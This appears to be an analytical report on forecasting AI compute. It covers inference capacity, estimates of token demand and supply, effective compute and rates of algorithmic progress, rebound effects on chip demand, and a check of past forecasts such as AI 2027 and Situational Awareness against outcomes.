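Inference capacity can also be estimated from a training run, without knowing the model's parameter count. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about 2. At equal utilisation, the chips that trained a model could therefore process three times as many tokens in the same time when running it. If a developer trained on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days (invented numbers), those chips could later handle 900 billion tokens a day, or 3.75 million workers at 240,000 tokens each. This estimate ignores the memory limits on decoding and leaves out any chips the developer didn't use for the run.

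### Shiller's two methods

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) compares demand with supply over a longer period. He counts "digital minds", meaning AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. He estimates demand by predicting when each possible use will become viable and how many people will adopt it. These uses include virtual friends, tutors, office workers and game characters.

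Shiller's supply estimate multiplies the world's FLOP/s by the fraction devoted to digital minds, then divides by the FLOP/s each one needs. In his moderate scenario for 2030, the world has 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds and each needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the world could run 44 million of them. That requirement is enough to run a small 7-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens a second. Median demand in 2030 is only 4.8 million, and Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit.

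The supply figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If each mind requires the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, the same hardware would support 62,000 minds instead of 44 million. Shiller also considers fractions from 0.001% to 10% of the world's compute, a 10,000-fold range.

Shiller's conclusion holds up better than those numbers do. Even if every digital mind needed a 405-billion-parameter model, at 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, median demand would take less than 1% of the world's compute in 2030. At the high end of his demand range, running 2.3 billion such minds at once would take about three times the world's compute. But Shiller expects people to use a virtual friend for about six hours a week, so 28 users could take turns on one continuously running instance. If that were typical, the minds would need about 10% of the world's compute at its rated speed. Rated speed overstates serving capacity several times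 over, so the true share could be 40% or more.

Demand depends as much on how long each instance runs as on how many instances there are. A forecast of 2 billion AI companions, each running for a small part of the day, may imply the same demand as a forecast of about 70 million instances running continuously.

### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It concluded, less optimistically than Shiller, that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for long agent tasks.

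Google reported processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, probably counting input as well as output. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have handled all of this existing traffic with Kimi K2.6, except at the longest context lengths.

Epoch AI calculated how many tokens coding agents would need to generate if every engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple. The result was 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The low end is based on Meta. The high end is based on reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The high end is doubtful because most engineers probably use much less than their spending limit.

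The date when demand overtakes supply depends heavily on which estimates are right. Demand grows by a factor of 10 a year and supply by a factor of 3.4, so the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9. For requests with 25,000 input tokens, supply was 6 billion tokens a second. The high estimate of demand, 4 billion, would overtake that in about five months, while the low estimate, 200 million, would take more than three years. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, the high estimate was already eight times supply, and the low estimate would overtake supply in ten months.

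Epoch AI counted only Blackwell chips, which leaves out most of the world's stock, but it also assumed that all of them served users. These errors roughly cancel if other developers use about the same share of their chips for inference as OpenAI (44%). Two other points suggest that its estimate was too pessimistic. It treated each request as new, so it largely ignored the computation that agents save by reusing cached input. If the later 4.6-fold growth figure continued to hold, the ratio of demand to supply would also grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold.

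The tenfold growth in demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts tokens from models of every size. Developers have been moving routine work to smaller, cheaper models, and a billion tokens from a small model may need less hardware than 100 million from a large one. Still, there were signs of scarcity in 2026. Anthropic reduced users' quotas at busy times and offered incentives to use its models at quieter ones, and chip rental prices rose by about 30%.

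Shiller and Epoch AI disagree less than it seems. Shiller asks whether the world could run enough digital minds if it wanted to, and allows them to be small. Epoch AI asks whether there is enough hardware for everyone to use a large model at today's prices. The world could have plenty of hardware for the first purpose and still be seriously short of it for the second.

### Serving against training

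Most of the chips that serve users can also train models, so a developer whose customers want more tokens has less compute left for research. The effect could be large within two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing around fourfold a year. Suppose a developer starts with 44% of its compute on inference, demand for its tokens grows tenfold a year, and each H100e serves 1.77 times as many tokens each year. The developer's inference hardware then has to grow 5.65-fold a year.

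| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Needed for inference | 44 | 249 | 1,405 |
| Left for training and research | 56 | 151 | 195 |
| Inference share | 44% | 62% | 88% |

Compute for training and research would grow 2.7-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the second. In the third, inference would need more than the company's entire capacity. Something would have to change before then, most likely prices, quotas or the size of the models customers use. A forecast that assumes both tenfold growth in usage and a fixed share for training therefore can't hold for long.

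Dean projected that compute would shift toward training and research, with the share serving customers falling from 33% in 2024 to 28% in 2026 and 13% by the end of 2027, as the leading developer kept its best models for its own research. Early evidence suggests the share has risen instead. Serving customers took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for inference in September 2025 was 44%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because they come from different kinds of evidence and the later one may include some internal use.

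Company accounts would settle the question best if they separated the costs of serving customers and research computing, but such figures usually appear months late. Until then, the size of training runs provides some evidence. If a developer's total capacity triples and its largest run still uses about 100,000 GPUs, as the GPT-6 Astra run did, the new chips have gone to other uses.

Quotas and prices are harder to interpret. A developer may limit customers' usage because demand exceeds its hardware capacity, or because it has reserved the hardware for a training run. Quotas that tighten only at busy times suggest excess demand, since a training run occupies its chips day and night. Developers can also use serving chips that are idle at quiet times to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, half of the serving chips are free on average.

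Customer traffic also excludes the inference that AI developers run for themselves. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A year at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000, so the pace can't last. But a few more doublings could make internal agents a significant user of OpenAI's chips, taking capacity from customers and training runs while adding nothing to revenue.

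## Adjusting hardware forecasts for better algorithms

A hardware forecast estimates how many operations a developer can perform, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Forecasters allow for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical FLOP} \times \text{efficiency gain since the base year}$$

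If training methods became nine times as efficient between 2024 and 2026, a 2026 run of 10^27 FLOP would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024 terms. A developer using 2024 methods would have needed that much compute to produce an equally good model. Researchers call this efficiency gain algorithmic progress, although it usually comes from better training data as well as better algorithms.

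### How researchers estimate the gain

Researchers can't observe the gain from better algorithms directly, so they estimate it from models with known training compute, release dates and test scores. They fit an equation relating the three, then use it to calculate how much less compute a later model needs for the same score.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

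$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" values that grow exponentially with a model's release date, and found the growth rates that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so the two growth rates together give the growth in effective compute.

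"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which is usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is more useful for describing past progress than for forecasting.

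A newer estimate uses a wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, $C$, for each of 179 models. They assumed that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, $F$:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much extra compute improves a model, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of $k$ is 0.168, an average from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

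The uncertainty comes mostly from $k$, which is estimated from only twelve models from one company. The first two Llama generations imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Its slope is lower, so the estimate attributes less of the improvement in other models to compute and more to better methods. Across the three generations, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

Both studies also assume that a model's methods don't influence how much compute its developer chooses to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the results. The equation overestimates the effect of compute if developers with better methods also train larger models, and underestimates it if developers with worse methods use more compute to make up for them.

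### Catching up and moving ahead

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an old result falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that score. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

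The weighted average depends heavily on one score level. The results table in the full post shows the compute needed to score 45 falling at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the average drops from 57-fold a year to about 25-fold. The median is therefore more believable. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

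Matching an old result is easier than setting a new record because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But a developer can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so distillation does little to advance the best models.

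In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a similar split among 809 models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years. For the best models, 80–90% of performance came from high training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. Methods shared across the industry contributed only a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.5-fold a year.

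Those results probably understate how much methods matter today. The best model in the data was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so the data largely exclude the shift to reasoning models that let GPT-5 surpass it with a training run that was probably smaller.

A catch-up rate is right for predicting when a smaller company could match today's best model, but it would give far too high a forecast of how good the best future models will be.

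### Revisions in 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raised its best guess of the rate to about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess covers all training, including the reinforcement learning that earlier estimates mostly missed. It is a personal judgement by Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, rather than the result of a new statistical model. As of November, Epoch AI's running list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, contained no newer estimate.

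A controlled experiment gave a much lower figure, a gain of 1.57 times a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what GPT-4.5 probably used, and they didn't test reinforcement learning.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
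|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Matching earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Patel and Han, September 2026 | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The ranges are not directly comparable. For example, Patel and Han's interval covers only the noise in their own experiment, while MIRI's range is for its overall estimate of 20.

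### How far the forecasts diverge

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference to the forecast within two years. The next table multiplies an assumed hardware growth rate of 2.5 times a year, in line with recent chip sales, by different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (hardware alone) | 2.5× | 6× |
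| 3× | 7.5× | 56× |
| 6× | 15× | 225× |
| 10× | 25× | 625× |

The two-year results depend much less on the assumed rate of hardware growth than on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Raising hardware growth from 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, the higher of Epoch AI's two published rates, would multiply any of the results by 1.7. Raising algorithmic progress from 2 to 50 times a year, the bottom and top of Epoch AI's range, multiplies the two-year result by 625.

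Suppose a hardware forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2.25 either way, as in the earlier example of compounding errors. If algorithmic progress is between 2 and 50 times a year, its effect over two years is uncertain by a factor of 25 either way. If the hardware and algorithmic errors are independent, algorithmic progress accounts for about 94% of the total variance, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if the range were narrowed to between 3 and 10 times a year, algorithmic progress would still account for about 70% of the variance.

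The errors look less extreme when expressed as time. At 6× algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years. At 3×, the same growth takes about two years and eight months. Using the wrong rate would therefore make the forecast date for reaching that level about eight months too early or too late.

### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic progress assumes that better methods help equally at every scale and that they would keep improving whatever happened to hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues dispute the first assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher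 level.

They then extrapolated these results to the compute that a notable model used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The improvements they studied came to a combined factor of 3,360 since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at larger scales, contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

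This makes it risky to extend the historical rate into the future. Much of the measured progress may have come from using more compute with the Transformer, which developers already had. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, modern models that grow along the historical trend gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as a standard Transformer, with no yearly gain. A forecast that starts in 2026 should use a current model for comparison, because developers have already made the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and can't gain from it again.

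*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence. Let $T$ be training compute and $A$ the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{capability index} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency both start at 1, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching 6.25 after two years. Multiplying the two gives 56 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 225 if they improve sixfold. If the gain from algorithms can't exceed the growth in compute, the result is 39 in both cases. Real algorithms are unlikely to follow such a strict limit, but the example shows how slower chip production could also reduce the benefit of better algorithms.

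There are good replies to this argument. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP, so their result for 2023 extrapolates a trend across about five orders of magnitude. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything else developed after 2023. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 though training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms don't explain well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If compute growth slowed, they might look for a different kind of improvement.

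### Experiments and data

Developers also need compute to discover better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

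Past algorithmic progress depended partly on growing supplies of chips for experiments. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage but assumes algorithms will keep improving at their historical rate would underestimate the shortage's effect.

The size of that effect is uncertain. One reply to the same article on the forum LessWrong argues that careful researchers could predict large-scale gains from small experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that extra research effort can probably make up for scarce compute more easily in AI than economists have found for similar substitutions in other fields. Both arguments suggest that algorithmic progress could fall by less than experiment compute does, although experiments would still need some hardware.

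Multiplying the gains from better data and better algorithms can also overstate the total. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient over six years, while newer model designs and training methods alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives 44, but using both together gave only about 15. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they combined several algorithmic improvements, which gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their individual effects.

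Most of the newer data sets in the experiment were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve data by filtering a fixed archive. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. But AI systems may be well suited to improving data, because they can train small models on different selections and compare the results, and this could speed up this part of algorithmic progress.

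Synthetic data can also make training look more efficient than it is. Suppose a large model uses 10^25 FLOP to generate examples and a small one uses 10^24 FLOP to learn from them. Published comparisons would usually count only the 10^24 FLOP. The small model takes little compute to train once the examples exist, but the developer needed hardware for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who estimated the developer's chip needs from the smaller number would underestimate them by a factor of 11.

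These objections are reasons to use a modest rate for the best models, perhaps 3 to 6 times a year, and to lower it if hardware growth slows. Epoch AI's figure of 10 times a year is possible, but it depends more on gains from reinforcement learning, and there is little public data on how much compute that uses.

### When to use each forecast

Physical compute is the right quantity for forecasting electricity use, spending and chip orders. If effective compute grows 225-fold while physical compute grows 6-fold, the developer has to buy and power only six times as much computing capacity. Effective compute is more useful for predicting how capable the resulting models will be, although even a good estimate of it isn't enough to predict which tasks they can perform.

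Forecasts about legal thresholds should also use physical compute. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the number of operations used in training, however efficiently the developer uses them. A forecast of how many models will cross it should therefore leave out the efficiency multiplier, except where better methods change how much compute developers choose to use.

For a forecast of how many models will have dangerous capabilities, the catch-up rate applies, because other developers are matching a capability that already exists. If a capability first required 10^25 FLOP, then two years later it would need about 10^24 FLOP if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, but only 4 × 10^22 if it falls 16-fold a year. A threshold that stayed at 10^25 FLOP would miss models trained with either amount. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators will have to lower their thresholds as training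 becomes more efficient.

An industry-wide average rate may also be wrong for an individual developer. Mertens and colleagues found that some models use compute 41 times as efficiently as others, even after allowing for developer and release date. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies can also keep their best methods secret. Two developers with the same hardware can therefore have quite different amounts of effective compute.

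### Why efficiency may not reduce demand for chips

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argued that more efficient training would probably increase demand for AI chips. Many commentators had predicted the opposite when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models. V3 had matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute.

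Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile because the same number of chips produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers buy more of it and give it work that people used to do. This is a version of the rebound effect, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865 after more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Whether total chip use rises depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises for each 1% fall in price. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ and prices fall to match, the number of chips needed changes by a factor of:

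$$g^{\,\text{elasticity} - 1}$$

Greater efficiency increases chip use if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing. One study put the elasticity for Amazon's cloud at 1.2 in 2013, but others found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. If efficiency tripled, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise chip use by 25%, while one of 0.5 would cut it by 42%.

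The lower estimates seriously challenge the rebound argument, but they come from rentals of ordinary cloud servers. They measure how customers respond to lower prices for the same product, whereas algorithmic progress also creates new products. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models' demand for computation has no natural limit, because more computation can keep improving their answers.

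Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), Meta reported that its electricity use for AI kept rising despite efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. These examples show that large efficiency improvements and rapid growth in chip demand can happen together, but not how much spending would have risen without the improvements.

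Demand could still level off eventually. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks AI will avoid this if it can replace human labour across many industries. If it can't, more efficient models would eventually reduce the number of chips needed.

For the next one to three years, supply matters more than this debate. Memory and packaging are scarce, and customers have already committed to much of the expected output. If better algorithms reduced the chips needed for one task, another buyer or task would probably use the spare ones. A forecaster should therefore not lower a production forecast because algorithms are improving, unless falling rental prices or cancelled orders show that suppliers can no longer sell everything they make.

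## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Several forecasts of AI compute are now old enough to check. The first year-end in Dean's projections for AI 2027 has passed. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected the size of the largest AI cluster for 2024 and 2026. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured how fast training compute was growing, and later models show how long that trend lasted. Forecasts of data centre electricity use are an older precedent.

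### Scoring a forecast

A fair comparison needs a forecast and an outcome in the same unit and for the same date. It should also compare growth rates, because an error in the starting count can cancel an error in growth. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world has 10 million chips when it has 8 million, and expects the number to double when it grows 2.5-fold (invented numbers). The forecast and the outcome are both 20 million, but the forecaster underestimated growth and will probably miss the next year's total.

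A detailed forecast should also be more accurate than an extrapolation that assumes the latest growth rate will continue. If it isn't, analyzing factories and contracts hasn't yet improved the prediction.

The "actual" figures are estimates too. Many of the errors in Epoch AI's counts of individual chips cancel in a world total, but a total of 20 million H100e is still too uncertain to show whether 18 million or 21 million was the better forecast. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because Dean took his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI's historical trend, and Epoch AI thanks him for feedback on the article in which it published the total.

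The table lists the main cases. It includes a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025, which Epoch AI analysed.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold | 1.1 |
| Dean | OpenAI's capacity, around the end of 2025 | 1.62 million H100e | 1.74 million | 1.1 |
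| Dean | Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | About 5 × 10^26 | 0.1 |
| Dean | Power for AI data centres, 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 24–30 gigawatts | 1.6–2 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1.1 million at one site | 1.1 |
| Aschenbrenner | World AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year | Almost 2 |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | Growth in the largest run, October 2017 to October 2021 | 18,000-fold | 4-fold | 0.0002 |
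| Survey of 421 forecasters | Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Extending growth from 2000–2005 | Growth in world data centre electricity, 2005–2010 | 2-fold | 1.56-fold | 0.8 |

### AI 2027's world total

Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then. About 16 million of those were running, assuming installation takes one quarter. Dean's forecast counts chips produced, so sales are the fairer comparison, and by that measure it was 10% too low.

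The forecast came that close because two errors in opposite directions offset each other. The next table compares Dean's figures with those implied by Epoch AI's total and its estimates of growth during 2025.

| | Dean | Implied by Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2023 | 4 million H100e | 1.7 million |
| Added in 2024 | 5 million | 4.9 million |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
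| Added in 2025 | 11 million | 13.3 million |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |

Dean started from a larger stock than Epoch AI, partly because he counted older chips. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Their figures for 2024 output are almost identical. In 2025, output grew 2.7-fold rather than the 2.2-fold Dean expected, so chip makers added about a fifth more computing power than he forecast.

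Extrapolating past growth would have done about as well as Dean's forecast. On his figures, the stock grew 2.1-fold in 2024, and annual output grew 2.5-fold. Repeating the stock's growth gives 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and repeating the growth in output gives 21 million. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a growth rate of 2.3 times a year for the stock of Nvidia's chips, which would take Dean's 8.5 million to about 20 million. Dean's analysis of packaging and memory therefore didn't improve the first year's forecast, although it gave him a reason to expect growth to continue.

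Dean forecast 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, and no published count covers that date yet. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 49 million by then. In May, Epoch AI thought that spending plans implied two- to threefold growth during 2026, which would give 40–60 million. Dean's forecast is at the bottom of that range, so it will probably be too low again.

He was much further off on electricity. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, or about 830 watts per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, or 1,500 watts per H100e. That estimate takes a data centre's total power to be 2.5 times the chips' rating. Elsewhere Epoch AI says it is roughly twice the rating, which would give 24 gigawatts.

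Even the lower figure is 60% above Dean's forecast. He assumed a data centre needs 1,000 watts per H100, but xAI's Colossus 1 had 1,390 watts of IT power per H100, before cooling. A forecaster who used Dean's 1,000-watt figure to check whether the world had enough power for its chips would have been too optimistic.

### AI 2027's figures for individual companies

Dean's forecasts for individual companies varied more in accuracy. For Google, Meta and xAI, the table shows his estimate of each company's computing power at the end of 2024 plus the gain he expected in 2025. For OpenAI, it shows his average for July 2025 to February 2026.

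| Company | Implied by Dean's figures | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2025 | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (chips used) | 1.62 million H100e | 1.74 million | 1.07 |
| Google (chips owned) | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 1.25 |
| Meta (chips owned) | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 0.85 |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.62 million | 0.41 |

The xAI forecast failed because Dean relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. At his assumed price, that would have bought 1.3 million H100e. The OpenAI forecast was very accurate, but the other three suggest that this was partly luck. An error of 15–25% seems more typical, and a forecast that depends on a single announcement could be off by much more.

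Dean also gave two figures for the leading company's 2025 compute spending, $12.5 billion in one table and $16 billion in another. OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion. A fair assessment has to include both figures, because choosing the closer one afterward would make the forecast look more precise than it was. For 2026 he gave $30 billion and $40 billion, both well below the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend.

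### The largest training run

The training forecast missed by far more than any of these. Dean expected the leading company to finish a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. The largest known run at that point was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about an eighth of the forecast.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. It scores each prediction by how fast events moved compared with the scenario. Overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, but compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception.

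Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, so the overall score depends on how much weight those seven get. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace rises to 75% and the median to 84%. The group prefers the lower score, which weights categories equally, because it thinks the hardest part of forecasting AI is knowing what a given amount of compute will achieve.

The group's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it acknowledged "extremely wide uncertainty". Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is above most estimates for GPT-4.5, so training compute may have grown somewhat, but far less than forecast. Dean put OpenAI's main 2024 run at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which means he expected about 13-fold growth. Growth from that run to Grok 4 was 1.7-fold, about a fifth of the predicted pace on a logarithmic scale.

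The error came from the share of OpenAI's hardware that Dean assigned to one model, because he forecast the company's total hardware almost exactly. He assumed that the 2024 run used 100,000 H100s and that Agent-1 used about 650,000 H100 equivalents for twice as long. The hardware behind leading runs has grown much more slowly than that. Epoch AI examined 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at its release. The computing power of the hardware used to train such models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

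That slower rate fits what OpenAI did next. GPT-4.5 probably used about 63,000 H100s in mid-2024. At growth of 2.4 times a year, a run in the spring of 2026 would use about 290,000 H100e. GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. Both counts are rough, but they are far closer to each other than to the 650,000 forecast for Agent-1, which was due even earlier.

A plain extrapolation of training FLOP would also have been more accurate than Dean's forecast. Growth of 4.5 times a year from GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came out in March 2023, gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. That is about three times too high, compared with eight times for Dean's forecast.

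### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner extrapolated that the largest training cluster would grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, from 100,000 H100 equivalents and 100 megawatts in 2024 to 1 million H100 equivalents and 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centres is very close to this forecast.

| Date | Aschenbrenner's trend | Largest site |
|---|---|---|
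| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 (Colossus 1, September) |
| Mid-2025 | 300,000 | 300,000 (New Carlisle, June) |
| Mid-2026 | 1 million | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
| January 2028 | 5.6 million | 3.7 million planned (Meta Hyperion) |

Aschenbrenner's power forecast also matched, as Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of IT power by September 2026. If he meant total site power, the comparable figure is about 1.3 gigawatts, which is still close for a forecast given in round numbers. The planned figure for 2028 is a third below his trend, so the forecast may become less accurate.

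Aschenbrenner correctly forecast how large sites would become, but he overestimated how much of a site one training run would use. His forecast was about clusters that train a model, and a large site doesn't have to devote all its compute to one model. In mid-2025 the forecast seemed to be running late, because the largest training jobs that companies had disclosed used only 100,000 to 150,000 GPUs. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's run used about a quarter of the 1 million H100e he had projected.

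His forecast of training compute has held up better than Dean's because he predicted slower growth. At his rate of 3.2 times a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Astra's chip count implies 0.6–1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at 30% utilisation. His forecast could still prove too low if the run was longer or used more chips than it seems.

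Aschenbrenner also expected AI to use 1–2% of US electricity in 2024 and 5% in 2026, which implies roughly 2.7% in 2025. Based on Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts for all chips sold, the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 would need about 24 gigawatts at full power. If 72% of that was in the United States and average use was 60–80% of the maximum, AI was drawing 10–14 gigawatts there. Average US demand is about 480 gigawatts, so AI's share would have been 2–3%.

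Some of his other forecasts are too vague to score. For example, he expected chip makers to ship "tens of millions" of AI accelerators in 2026. The sales trend implies about 29 million H100e, but twice that number would also fit the forecast.

### The 2018 trend

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI wrote that it was worth preparing for the consequences if this growth continued, but didn't predict that it would.

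The trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months had already stopped. The last model to set a record on that trend was AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing the board game Go that Google's DeepMind announced in October 2017. No model used more compute until August 2021. By that October, the language model Megatron-Turing NLG had used about four times as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend would have given 14 doublings in those four years, or 18,000-fold growth. Extended to July 2025, the trend would have reached about 5 × 10^31 FLOP, or 100,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

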